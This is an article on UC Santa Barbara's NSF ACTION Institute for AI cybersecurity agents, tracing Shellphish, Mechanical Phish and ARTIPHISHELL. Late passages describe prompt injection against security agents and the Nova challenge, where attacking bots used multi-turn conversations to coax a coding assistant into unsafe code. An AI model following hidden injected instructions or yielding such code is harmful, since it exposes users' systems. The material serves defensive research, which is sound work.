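# The NSF ACTION Institute: AI agents for cybersecurity at UC Santa Barbara

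## From hacking contests to a national institute, 2001 to 2023

The NSF AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION) develops artificial intelligence to defend computer systems. Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), leads the institute, whose researchers work at about a dozen American universities. It opened in June 2023 with a five-year, $20 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), to which the Department of Homeland Security and IBM contribute. It mainly studies "intelligent security agents", software that reasons, learns and carries out defensive tasks, alone or with people and other agents. The institute aims to build agents that find flaws, detect attacks, identify the attackers and respond to breaches.

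### Flaws, patches and capture the flag

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner never intended, such as giving up a password or running the attacker's own code. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. Anyone who finds the flaw can use it until it is patched, which can take a long time. DARPA (2016), the US Defense Department's research agency, gave the example of the Heartbleed bug, which was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers. The agency also cited an estimate that such flaws last 10 months on average before anyone finds and patches them. Specialists searched millions of lines of code largely by hand, so defenders wanted to automate the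 work.

Security students and professionals practise these skills in contests called capture the flag (CTF). Some contests consist of separate puzzles, but *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) uses the name only for interactive contests, in which every team receives an identical server running deliberately flawed programs. Each team looks for flaws in its own copy, patches them, and uses what it learns to break into the other teams' copies. The "flag" is a secret string stored in each program, and a team proves a break-in by giving the stolen string to the organisers. An automated checker keeps testing whether the programs still work, so no team can protect itself by switching them off.

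Vigna began running live exercises for UCSB students in 2001. The 2002 exercise was more like a treasure hunt, in which a graduate class split into two teams that raced to break into a simulated payroll system and transfer money, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The 2002 iCTF*. The organisers also wanted the recorded traffic for research on multi-step attacks. In December 2003 Vigna opened the contest to other universities, and in 2004 teams from four European countries joined and it became the International Capture The Flag, or iCTF. UC Santa Barbara's *iCTF* gives 14 teams for 2003, while Vigna and colleagues give seven. The contest's site names seven participating institutions, so the lower figure may be a count of schools. By 2013 the contest had 123 teams and more than 1,300 students from 40 countries, according to KEYT's *World's Largest Computer Hacking Contest Happening at UCSB* (2013).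 The iCTF still runs, and ACTION now sponsors it.

The hacking team Shellphish came out of the same classes. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), Vigna founded it in 2005 to compete alongside graduate students at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. A UCSB team had placed second there the year before, and in July 2005 Shellphish beat seven other teams to win. The roster that UC Santa Barbara published afterwards includes Christopher Kruegel, then at the Technical University of Vienna and later one of ACTION's leaders. When Bejtlich asked in *Short Interview with Giovanni Vigna* (2005) whether the team had practised, Vigna replied that it hadn't really, but that organising a contest every year had perhaps given it more experience. The team has since spread to Arizona State and Purdue, and it competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 (UC Santa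 Barbara, *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round*, 2025).

### Mechanical Phish and the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was a capture-the-flag contest between programs. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, confirms and repairs software flaws without human help. The systems had no access to source code and worked on binaries, the compiled form of software that a processor runs. To keep the task feasible, DARPA wrote a miniature operating system called DECREE, which accepted only seven kinds of request from programs, compared with more than 300 on Linux. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible, so the results may not carry over to everyday software.

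According to UC Santa Barbara's *Cyber-Gladiators*, 104 teams started. Shellphish put off the work for almost a year, then built a prototype in the two and a half weeks before the qualifying round. The prototype crashed 42 of roughly 130 unfamiliar programs and prevented crashes in 49. This result earned Shellphish a place among the seven finalists and $750,000 to build the real system, Mechanical Phish.

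*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looked for crashes first and then tried to turn them into exploits. It began by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. The fuzzer it used, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and alters it further, gradually reaching deeper into the program. Fuzzing can handle fairly large programs but gets stuck at checks that very few inputs pass. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input match one exact value, a random guess at those bytes succeeds about once in four billion tries.

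Symbolic execution has the opposite strengths. It treats a program's inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and collects an equation or inequality at every check along a path. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them and so reach a chosen part of the code. A four-byte check is easy for this method, but it is slow and scales badly to large programs. Shellphish therefore combined the two in a tool called Driller:

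1. AFL ran until it stopped finding new parts of the program.
2. Driller retraced the inputs that AFL had already found, using the UCSB lab's analysis framework angr, and looked along each path for branches that no input had yet taken.
3. The solver computed inputs that would take those branches.
4. AFL received the new inputs and went on altering them from there.

A crash shows that something is wrong, but an exploit has to take control of the program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate how to turn a crash into an exploit with a function that sets aside 20 bytes for a user's name and never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the function ends. Mechanical Phish traced the crashing input symbolically and found that bytes 21 to 24 controlled that address. It then constrained the first 20 bytes to equal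 a short piece of attack code and the next four to equal that code's location in memory. Any input that met both constraints was a working exploit, and the solver produced one. The system had ready-made techniques for only four types of crash, which the team chose because it expected them in the contest.

For defence, a component called Patcherex applied general hardening to every program, whatever its flaw. For example, it encrypted return addresses, which blocks many attacks of the kind just described. Because hardening slows a program down, Patcherex also optimised the code to recover time and memory. Some additions were tactics against rival teams. The team put a back door into its patched programs in case a rival copied them, along with an instruction that could freeze a widely used emulator. During the final, that instruction froze the organisers' display system.

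The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, over 95 rounds. In each round a team's score for a program was the product of three numbers:

score = availability (0 to 100) × security (1 or 2) × evaluation (1 to 2)

Availability measured how well the program still worked and how fast. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose with the share of opponents the team broke into. A team whose program had full availability and had not been broken into, and which broke into two of its six opponents, earned 100 × 2 × 1.33, or about 267 points. Installing a patch set the program's availability to zero for one round. Since a break-in halved the score, a patch had to prevent about two rounds of break-ins to make up for the points lost during installation.

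Mechanical Phish came third and won another $750,000. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and Xandra, from TECHx, won $1 million for second place. DARPA confirmed third place only on 7 August, after an extended check during which the fourth-placed team had seemed likely to move up.

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, was the best attacker in the field, exploiting 15 of the 82 programs, while the next best system exploited 11. But the team hurt its score by deciding, hours before the start, to install every patch as soon as it was ready. In contests between people nearly every flaw gets attacked, but here the machines exploited only a fraction of them, so many patches sacrificed a round without preventing an attack. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later recalculated the scores under other strategies. Mechanical Phish would have scored 271,506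 points and won if it had patched only the programs it could itself exploit. Even a system that neither attacked nor patched would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish did. These are a losing team's own simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that every team could find such improvements in hindsight. Still, Mayhem's performance supports the point about patching, because it broke down midway through the final and stopped finding new exploits, but kept its lead by remaining inactive.

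### Adding people back in

Shellphish was the only team to qualify both for DARPA's final and for the human DEF CON contest that followed it, so it ran Mechanical Phish alongside its own players. The system used the players' interactions with each program as starting points for its search. Mechanical Phish built on this human input to find more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered.

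Those players were expert hackers, who are scarce. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) tested whether people with no security training could give the same kind of help. They used 85 Cyber Grand Challenge programs that a person could operate by typing text, and recruited five computer science undergraduates and about 300 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a short description of a program, a log of earlier sessions and a list of messages the program could print but had not yet printed, and was asked to make the program do something new. The fuzzer then built on whatever the workers typed, whereas an unassisted Mechanical Phish would have started from the single word "fuzz".

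| Method | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and students alone | 1 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 42.9% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzing and human help | 48 | 52.4% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and human help | 56 | 53.5% |

Human help raised the number of bugs found from 36 to 56, or 55%, although people working alone found almost nothing. They helped by understanding what a program was for. One program took pizza orders and required the customer to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automated tools reached 19% of its code, and the human helpers reached 52%. The experiments together cost about $2,000 in crowd work.

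The sample favoured human help because the researchers had left out programs whose input a person could not read. On the few programs that required technical knowledge but had little everyday meaning, human help added almost nothing to fuzzing, and symbolic execution did better. The five undergraduates barely changed the overall results, though they found one bug without the fuzzer. Even so, the experiment gave Vigna, Kruegel and their co-authors quantitative evidence for letting machines direct the work and call on people where they get stuck. Cooperation between agents and people later became a large part of the ACTION proposal. The ACTION award funded none of this earlier work, which predates it by at least six years.

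### The 2023 award

In May 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes. ACTION was the only one under the theme "Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity"; others studied agriculture, education and the brain. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, endorsed the new institutes. She had congratulated the Cyber Grand Challenge winners in 2016, when she was DARPA's director.

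The UCSB proposal included an imagined attack on a city called New Esperanza, which UC Santa Barbara's *Hespanha* (2023) retells. Hackers aligned with a hostile state slip a flawed component into open-source software the city uses. They enter the aqueduct's network with credentials from underground forums, plant destructive malware and shut off both water and power. Suspicious activity goes unnoticed at several points. Sonia Fernandez, writing for the university, compared the scenario to the SolarWinds campaign, in which attackers reached several US government agencies through a supplier's monitoring software. Vigna argued that security operations centres had too few people to follow events in such complex networks, and that existing AI tools, already routinely used for tasks such as spotting malicious documents, did not help enough. "What we don't have are entities that are capable of reasoning,"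 Vigna said in Illinois CS's *NSF supports new AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and OperatioN* (2023). The plan divides the work into eight research thrusts, four on AI and four on security.

The award, number 2229876, runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. NSF commits the five-year total of $20 million in stages. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data, listed $8,278,210 as committed by 27 August 2024, about 41% of the total, and the sum may well have grown since. At least $1 million of the committed money came from NSF's account for donations. This is probably IBM's share, though the entry doesn't list a donor. The entry shows no cuts or extensions to the award.

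The ACTION Institute would not be due for renewal before 2028. Three of the first seven NSF AI institutes have reached the end of their five years. NSF renewed two of them in 2026 and left the third to wind down, according to a company blog post, Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026). NSF's budget is also in dispute. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the White House asked in April 2026 for a 54% cut and repeated other proposals that Congress had rejected the year before.

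### People and campuses

Three UCSB professors lead the project with Vigna. Kruegel has worked with Vigna for years on intrusion detection and malware analysis. Ambuj Singh studies both machine learning on networks and teams of people and AI, and João Hespanha works on control systems and game theory, the mathematics of choosing a move when an opponent is choosing too. In March 2026, the ACTION Institute listed Kruegel as the executive committee member responsible for links to industry and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley as the committee's lead for foundational AI research. The institute also had an evaluator from UCSB's education department and an external advisory board with members from Intel and Cisco.

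Berkeley's group is strong in AI. At the launch, CITRIS, a University of California research institute, named Dawn Song as the group's leader and also placed Russell, Pieter Abbeel, David Wagner and Bin Yu on the executive committee. Purdue supplies six faculty members and much of the expertise on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control equipment such as pumps and power plants. Purdue's lead researcher, Dongyan Xu, heads the institute's applied security research, according to the university's *NSF funds institute to research AI-powered cybersecurity*. At Illinois, Bo Li combines learning from data with logical rules to give guarantees about how a system will behave, and Gang Wang applies the AI work to tasks such as detecting threats.

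Georgia Tech's share of the award is $1.5 million. Wenke Lee, a security researcher, and Xiaoming Huo, from industrial and systems engineering, planned to supervise doctoral students jointly and write course material. Georgia Tech's *New $20 Million NSF Award Paves the Way for AI Innovation* also gives the full membership as of 18 May 2023, which came to 11 universities:

- UC Santa Barbara (lead)
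- UC Berkeley
- Georgia Tech
- Norfolk State University
- Purdue University
- Rutgers University
- University of Chicago
- University of Illinois Chicago
- University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign
- University of Virginia
- University of Washington

By 27 November 2026, the ACTION Institute counted 12 universities on its website but did not name the new one in the text. Five of its partners are federally designated minority-serving institutions, and one partner, Norfolk State, is a historically Black university.

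## The research plan for security agents and for securing AI

When the institute opened in 2023, many defenders already used machine learning, but mostly to automate single tasks or monitor one part of a system. The ACTION Institute wanted its agents to cover every stage of defence and learn from each attack. Its plan has four AI thrusts, which develop general capabilities that the institute calls its AI stack, and four security thrusts, which apply those capabilities.

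| Thrust | Subject | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Domain knowledge | Represent expert knowledge so that an agent can go on learning and reasoning with it |
| AI-2 | People and agents | Let people teach agents what they know, and divide the tasks between them well |
| AI-3 | Groups of agents | Assess what several agents can do together while an adversary interferes |
| AI-4 | Game theory | Model an attacker's choices, guarantee a level of detection, and deceive skilled attackers |
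| SEC-1 | Vulnerability assessment | Judge flaws and threats in the context of a particular system |
| SEC-2 | Intrusion detection | Detect attacks with agents that resist evasion and tampering |
| SEC-3 | Attribution | Work out who is behind an attack and which attackers cooperate |
| SEC-4 | Response and recovery | Repair the damage and leave the system harder to attack |

The ACTION Institute's *knowledge transfer* page lists papers up to 2025, and they cover much of the AI half of the research plan. Several concern continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without losing what it learned before, and others examine how people make decisions with AI advice. Some have little to do with security, such as a paper on viral marketing and another on the geometry of point sets. It is hard to tell from the list how much of this general work is used in a working security agent.

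### One intrusion, four stages

Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues describe an imagined intrusion in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of how security teams produce and share information about attacks. An employee opens a PDF attachment, and a script inside it downloads malware. The malware contacts a server that the attacker controls, scans the company's network and finds a database service with Log4Shell, a widely known flaw. It breaks into the service and sends out gigabytes of data. Each of the four security thrusts would give an agent a task in this scenario.

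Vulnerability assessment starts before the email arrives. An agent with information about the network could identify that the database has the flaw, holds sensitive data and accepts connections from office computers. It would then prioritize this patch over hundreds of less urgent ones. This stage also includes automated bug finding and repair, which is the purpose of ARTIPHISHELL, a later system from the Shellphish team.

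Three sensors each record part of the attack. A sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files, flags the PDF. A network monitor flags the traffic to the attacker's server, and software on the company's computers logs the scanning. A detection agent would recognise the three alerts as one attack, ideally before the data left the company's network.

To attribute an attack, an agent would compare the server, the malware and the order of the steps with those of earlier campaigns. A match would be evidence but not proof, because criminals share and copy tools. The plan also covers cooperation between attackers, because one group may have written the malware and another used it.

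Response and recovery would mean isolating the infected computer, blocking the attacker's server, closing the flaw and restoring the database. The agent might propose taking the database offline at once, but a manager might know that the company can't ship anything without it. The research on people and agents addresses situations like this. Afterwards, the agent would add what it had learned to the knowledge it uses for the next vulnerability assessment.

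### What a game-theoretic guarantee means

An attacker can study a defence and adapt to it, so the institute turned to game theory for "provable guarantees" about how well a defence plan will work. A small example with invented numbers shows what such a guarantee involves.

A company has two servers, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker, and can monitor only one at a time. The attacker chooses one server and gains its full value if nobody is monitoring it, and nothing otherwise. If the company always monitors the first server, the attacker goes for the second and gains 5. Suppose instead that the company chooses at random each day and monitors the first server with probability p. The attacker's expected gain is then:

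- from the first server, 10 × (1 − p)
- from the second server, 5 × p

Raising p, the probability that the company monitors the first server, protects that server and exposes the second. The attacker's best expected gain is lowest when both targets offer the same gain, so 10 × (1 − p) = 5 × p, which gives p = 2/3. Either target then yields an expected 10/3, or about 3.3. Knowing p doesn't help the attacker do better, as long as the day's choice stays secret. The company can't do better either, because an attacker who picks the first server a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time expects 10/3 whatever the company monitors.

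The guarantee holds only for the game as written. If the second server were really worth 8 to the attacker, an attack on it would yield an expected 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, which is above the promised limit. Real networks have thousands of machines, monitoring misses things, and defenders have to guess what an attacker wants. Building a game that resembles the network closely enough for its guarantee to be useful is therefore harder than the mathematics.

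### Turning an attack into shared intelligence

Before other organisations can use what a victim learns from an attack, the victim must turn its own records into cyber threat intelligence, which is organised information about attackers, their methods and their traces. In work supported by the ACTION award and the Office of Naval Research, Vasan and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found little research on this step. Of these papers, 44 dealt with collecting evidence, 16 with turning it into intelligence, and 71 with using intelligence that others had shared (eight papers are counted twice).

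The researchers also surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations. Fifteen used scripts to go through their logs, 13 analysed them by hand, and only three used large language models. Seventeen had trouble ensuring that shared intelligence did not expose private information.

The team then tested three language models on the work: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. Victims almost never release raw evidence, so the team produced its own by running 49 malware samples in a sandbox and replaying five real attack campaigns on a small network built for the purpose. Two analysts independently worked out the right answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. The results below exclude the material the team used to tune its prompts.

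| Task | Test material | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the malware's traces | 1,472 traces in 45 sandbox reports | Found 25–31%; 51–78% of reported traces were correct |
| Name the attacker's techniques | 254 technique labels in the same reports | F1 score of 0.71–0.72 |
| Remove the victim's details | 92 identifying values in 4 incident reports | Missed 0–3 with privacy first, 3–10 with usefulness first |
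| Write the findings in a standard format | 38 correct links across 4 attacks | Included 34–38 correct links and 14–35 wrong ones |

An F1 score combines how much a method finds with how often its findings are correct, and 1 is perfect. A public library of detection rules scored 0.16 on the same task. For the malware's traces, a simple rule that listed everything the malware had created or changed missed nothing, but 59% of its list was harmless. Recipients use such lists to block files and addresses, so one false entry can cause trouble at every organisation that receives it. The models made fewer false reports, but they tended to rely on how suspicious a file looked and missed ordinary-looking files that the malware had altered.

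Removing private details depended on policy as much as on skill. A computer's name looks the same whether it belongs to the victim or the attacker, and some details both identify the victim and help other defenders. When the prompt put privacy first, GPT-5.5 also removed 50 values that identified nobody. Sending an unredacted report to an outside company's model also discloses the information the victim wants to protect. GLM 5.2, which an organisation can run on its own computers, was about as good at redaction as the other two models.

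These tests were small and did not really evaluate agents, because each model received a whole report and one instruction, with no chance to divide up the evidence or check its own claims. Vasan and colleagues expect agents that work in several steps to do better, but have not yet tried them. Stronger models have since come out, so the low share of traces found may already be out of date.

### Attribution, response and a simulated city

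*From Payload to Plugin* is about attributing JavaScript injection campaigns across the whole web. In these campaigns, attackers insert code into other people's websites so that visitors' browsers run it. The paper, by Ravindu De Silva and seven co-authors, including Kruegel and Vigna, won a Distinguished Paper Award in November 2026 at CCS, a leading computer security conference. The team came from UCSB, Google and George Mason University. The ACTION Institute announced the prize as recognition of its researchers, but it is unclear whether the institute's NSF award helped pay for the work.

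Elisa Bertino of Purdue has led the research on response and recovery since 2024, according to the ACTION Institute. Researchers can try out such agents on a testbed on Amazon's cloud, among other places. The ACTION award supported the testbed, which Yeke, Yu and colleagues describe in *GATE*. It simulates a smart city, a power plant and a waterworks, much like the New Esperanza of the original proposal. In the test attack, a phishing website leads to the theft of industrial plans, then to an explosion at the power plant and an overflowing water tank.

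The testbed has two agents. SAIN works out safe limits for the plant's control values and enforces them. The limits vary with the plant's state, since a setting that is normal during start-up may be dangerous later. ATLAS, which dates from 2021, before the award, reconstructs an attack from system records. Yeke and colleagues still planned to add agents for correlating alerts, sharing findings and working with people. They gave no figures for how well the first two performed, so the testbed shows how the parts might work together but does not yet show that they stop attacks.

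Other researchers are already handing more of incident response to language models. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), which has no known connection to ACTION, describes one agent that proposes recovery actions and another that turns them into commands. The system tries the actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, so that a mistaken command does its damage there. It chooses between the actions based on the estimated cost of recovery.

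### Detectors under attack

Attackers can target defences that learn from examples. They can disguise malware until a detector misses it, which is called evasion, or tamper with the examples the detector learns from. Detectors also get worse without any attack because malware keeps changing, which researchers call concept drift.

Bertino's group at Purdue studied drift and evasion together, with support from the ACTION award and another NSF grant. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used Windows malware from March to December 2024. In the months they compared, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. Their detector, AdvDA, adapts by training on older samples and 500 recent ones to learn features that the two sets share.

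The researchers tested the malware detector against two kinds of attacker. One knows everything about the detector and makes tiny changes to the numbers it receives as input. The other sees only the detector's score for a program, and rearranges the program without changing what it does. As a defence, the researchers trained the detector on disguised malware labelled as malware.

| Training | Full-knowledge attacks that succeed | Score-only attacks that succeed | Undisguised malware detected | Training cost per month |
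|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 13% | 70% | 0.24 hours |
| Against full-knowledge attacks | 3% | 14% | 67% | 0.90 hours |
| Against score-only attacks, recent malware | 100% | 5% | 70% | 0.76 hours |
| Against score-only attacks, old and recent malware | 100% | 3% | 31% | 18.40 hours |

Training against either attack gave no useful protection against the other. Even the defence in the second row failed 76% of the time when the attacker's changes were four times as large as those in training. So a defender has to anticipate both the kind of attack and its strength.

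The 100% figure is a worst case because the full-knowledge attacker changes only the detector's numerical input and would still have to build a working program that produces that input. The attack tests used only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, in sets of 54 to 541 samples. Li and colleagues did not examine tampering with the training data, the other danger named in the plan.

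Another approach to drift is to look at what a program does, which malware authors find harder to change than a file's contents. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Trident*, working at Berkeley with David Wagner, an ACTION researcher. This is affiliated work because the money came from an Air Force grant and gifts from the Noyce Foundation, Google and OpenAI.

The team gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on programs' behaviour. When asked directly for a verdict, the model caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless files. That rate is far too high in practice, since most files are harmless. The researchers therefore had the model write detection rules instead, and it produced 13,998 from 4,307 malware samples. They kept the 8,648 that ran properly and raised no false alarms on 7,006 harmless files.

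Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and a conventional detector that examines files without running them. Over the following 12 months of data, it caught 96.4% of malware and flagged 0.03% of harmless files. The conventional detector alone caught 93.6% and flagged 0.1%. Its performance dropped in the later months, while Trident's held steady without retraining.

Most of that malware dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data might have included it. To check, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of unseen samples, close to the 94.2% that rules alone caught in the older data. But the team couldn't obtain new harmless files, so the false-alarm rate on current software remains unknown. Trident also needs a sandbox run for every file, which can take five minutes or more, and some malware detects the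 sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour.

Moving a detector to a differently configured network can cause the same sort of failure. The ACTION Institute reported that in summer 2026 Xiaoming Huo's lab at Georgia Tech worked with Hespanha on a method to verify whether a security model adapts reliably to new conditions.

### From detectors to AI agents

ChatGPT had been public for only about six months when the institute opened, and the published summary of the research plan does not mention large language models. It describes agents that reason over stored knowledge, learn continually and plan with game theory. A language model already contains much of the general security knowledge that the first AI thrust was meant to represent. In the threat-intelligence tests, the models had enough knowledge of attackers' techniques but had trouble deciding whether the evidence supported a particular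 one. Some of the work therefore shifts from giving an agent knowledge to checking its conclusions.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that the plan did not cover in this form. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model may follow them. Security agents are especially exposed because their job includes reading emails, files and logs that attackers have written. The institute's 2025 publications include StruQ, a defence from Wagner's group that separates a user's instructions from outside data, and *ChatBug*, a paper on a weakness that arises from the fixed format in which chat models receive conversations.

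Bo Li of Illinois works on securing agents more generally, and the ACTION Institute scheduled a talk by Li at UCSB on 20 November 2026 about risk assessment, runtime guardrails and certification. A guardrail checks what an agent is about to do and blocks actions that break a rule, such as sending a password outside the company. Certification aims for a stronger result, a proof that the agent's behaviour stays within set limits under stated conditions. Like the two-server guarantee, the proof doesn't cover attacks outside those conditions. Guardrails can cover situations that nobody has managed to formalise, but they can miss actions they should block.

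ACTION researchers organised a workshop on AI agents in cyber attack and defence for December 2026, and the AI company Perplexity chose ACTION member Ninghui Li of Purdue as the first director of its institute for the security of frontier AI, according to the ACTION Institute.

PurpCorn-PLAN, a team from Illinois, tested defences for language models in the first Amazon Nova AI Challenge. The team included Gang Wang and the doctoral student Hadjer Benkraouda, both ACTION researchers. According to the ACTION Institute, the team won the defending side of the competition and $250,000. The institute did not say in its announcement that its NSF award funded the team.

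Attacking teams built bots that used conversations of several turns to try to get a coding assistant to produce unsafe code. Defending teams all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, built by Amazon, and added safeguards such as reasoning about a request before answering and repairing flaws in the code. Amazon used a code-analysis tool and human experts to identify malicious responses. The scoring also considered the variety of the attacks and whether the assistant still wrote working code, so a defender could not win by refusing every request.

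The institute suggested that the team's research could matter for healthcare, finance and transport. The announcement included no scores, so it is unclear how far ahead the winners were. The contest covered only coding assistants built on one fairly small model, so it is also hard to say how well the winners' safeguards would work on a larger agent with access to real systems.

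## ARTIPHISHELL and the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

Shellphish built ARTIPHISHELL for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. Like the Cyber Grand Challenge, AIxCC was a contest between cyber reasoning systems. This time the systems received the source code of real open-source software in C and Java, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and could use large language models. The organisers planted most of the flaws. They modelled these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data.

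Seven of 42 teams reached the final and received $2 million each. The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and the systems competed without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

### How the contest awarded points

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the rules and results from the organisers' records, the finalists' code and discussions with the teams. In each challenge, a system had 12 hours to examine a whole codebase or 6 hours to examine a set of recent changes. It could submit four things:

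- a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real, worth 2 points
- a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working, worth 6 points
- an assessment of whether a flaw report supplied by the organisers is genuine, worth 1 point
- a bundle, which links submissions about the same flaw, worth half the combined points of the proof and patch, plus 1 point for linking a proof to a supplied report and 2 for linking a patch to one

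A single wrong link made the whole bundle's points negative. Proofs, patches and assessments lost up to half their value as time passed:

points = weight × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier, in which r is the share of its counted submissions that were correct:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system submits a proof and a working patch halfway through a challenge. It earns 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for bundling them. The total of 9 is six times what the proof alone would earn. If only half the team's submissions were correct, the multiplier would be 0.9375, reducing the 9 points to about 8.4. At 90% accuracy the multiplier is 0.9999, so a team gained almost nothing by eliminating its last few errors.

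A patch had to build, pass the program's functional tests and stop every proof that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw it addressed. Redundant patches counted as inaccurate, but duplicate proofs carried no penalty.

### From source code to tested patch

ARTIPHISHELL had more than sixty AI agents, according to UC Santa Barbara. The agents had narrow jobs, such as writing test inputs or criticising a proposed patch. Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components, which is compatible with the university's figure because one component can contain several agents and a fuzzer may contain none.

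ARTIPHISHELL looked for flaws in two ways at once. The first was fuzzing, starting from inputs that Shellphish had collected from public sources before the contest. Random changes work badly on structured input. If a program takes database queries, nearly every randomly altered query is invalid, and the program rejects it before any interesting code runs. Shellphish addressed this with Grammar Guy, described in *AIxCC finals* (2025) by Trail of Bits, a rival finalist. A language model writes a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs, and the fuzzer generates inputs from it. The model then revises the grammar based on which parts of the program the inputs failed to reach. Another component used a language model to annotate the program so that the fuzzer could detect progress that a count of visited code would miss.

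The second way was to read the code. Language models and conventional code-analysis tools each scored suspicious-looking places in the code, and a weighted vote ranked them. An agent then wrote a short Python program to generate an input that reached the suspicious code, and revised the program until the input triggered the flaw. The agent could use a debugger and check which lines had run. The fuzzer used the agent's failed attempts as new starting points, and its discoveries went back to the agents.

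Mechanical Phish had relied on symbolic execution to pass checks that stopped its fuzzer. ARTIPHISHELL instead used language models to write inputs to pass such checks. Of the teams the study compared, only Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, still used a form of symbolic execution to find flaws.

Once ARTIPHISHELL had proof of a flaw, it looked for the cause, which may be far from the line where the program crashes. A statistical method analysed the crashes, an agent investigated the code, and the system combined their results into a ranking of possible causes. Two kinds of patcher then proposed repairs. One was a group of agents that could explore the code at length, and the other made a single request to a language model with the relevant analysis attached.

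ARTIPHISHELL checked each candidate patch by rebuilding the program, running up to 20 proofs of the flaw, running the project's own tests, asking a language model whether the repair was superficial, and fuzzing the repaired program for five minutes. It then held the patch for at least an hour while it looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all the known crashes, and it never submitted a patch without a proof.

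Although the system used AI agents, Shellphish spent far more in the final on ordinary computing ($54,900) than on language models ($2,900, about 6% of the language-model budget).

### What the seven systems found

Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 and patched 15, taking an average of two hours. These totals combine all the teams' successes, so no single system did as well.

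The finalists also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java code and none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12. The researchers counted only 63 planted flaws, perhaps because they left out five challenges the organisers had not scored.

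Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the parts of the programs that contained them, it found 34 of the 63. The finalists' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. The researchers credit this mainly to language models, which could work out input formats and follow the logic of the code.

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer called the flaws planted in the project "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. Yet all the finalists missed the same two of the six. Triggering those two required exact cryptographic calculations, and language models kept making arithmetic mistakes.

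### Why Shellphish came fifth

The points for proofs, patches, assessments and bundles are from before the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Bundles | Assessments | Correct submissions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 | 171.10 | 136.38 | 5.99 | 91.27% | 392.76 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.49 | 101.21 | 65.29 | 1.00 | 89.33% | 219.35 |
| Theori | 58.12 | 110.34 | 53.57 | 4.97 | 44.44% | 210.68 |
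| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 77.60 | 28.28 | 6.52 | 53.77% | 153.70 |
| Shellphish | 47.94 | 54.31 | 25.29 | 8.47 | 94.83% | 135.89 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 | 14.22 | 10.97 | 9.80 | 89.23% | 105.03 |
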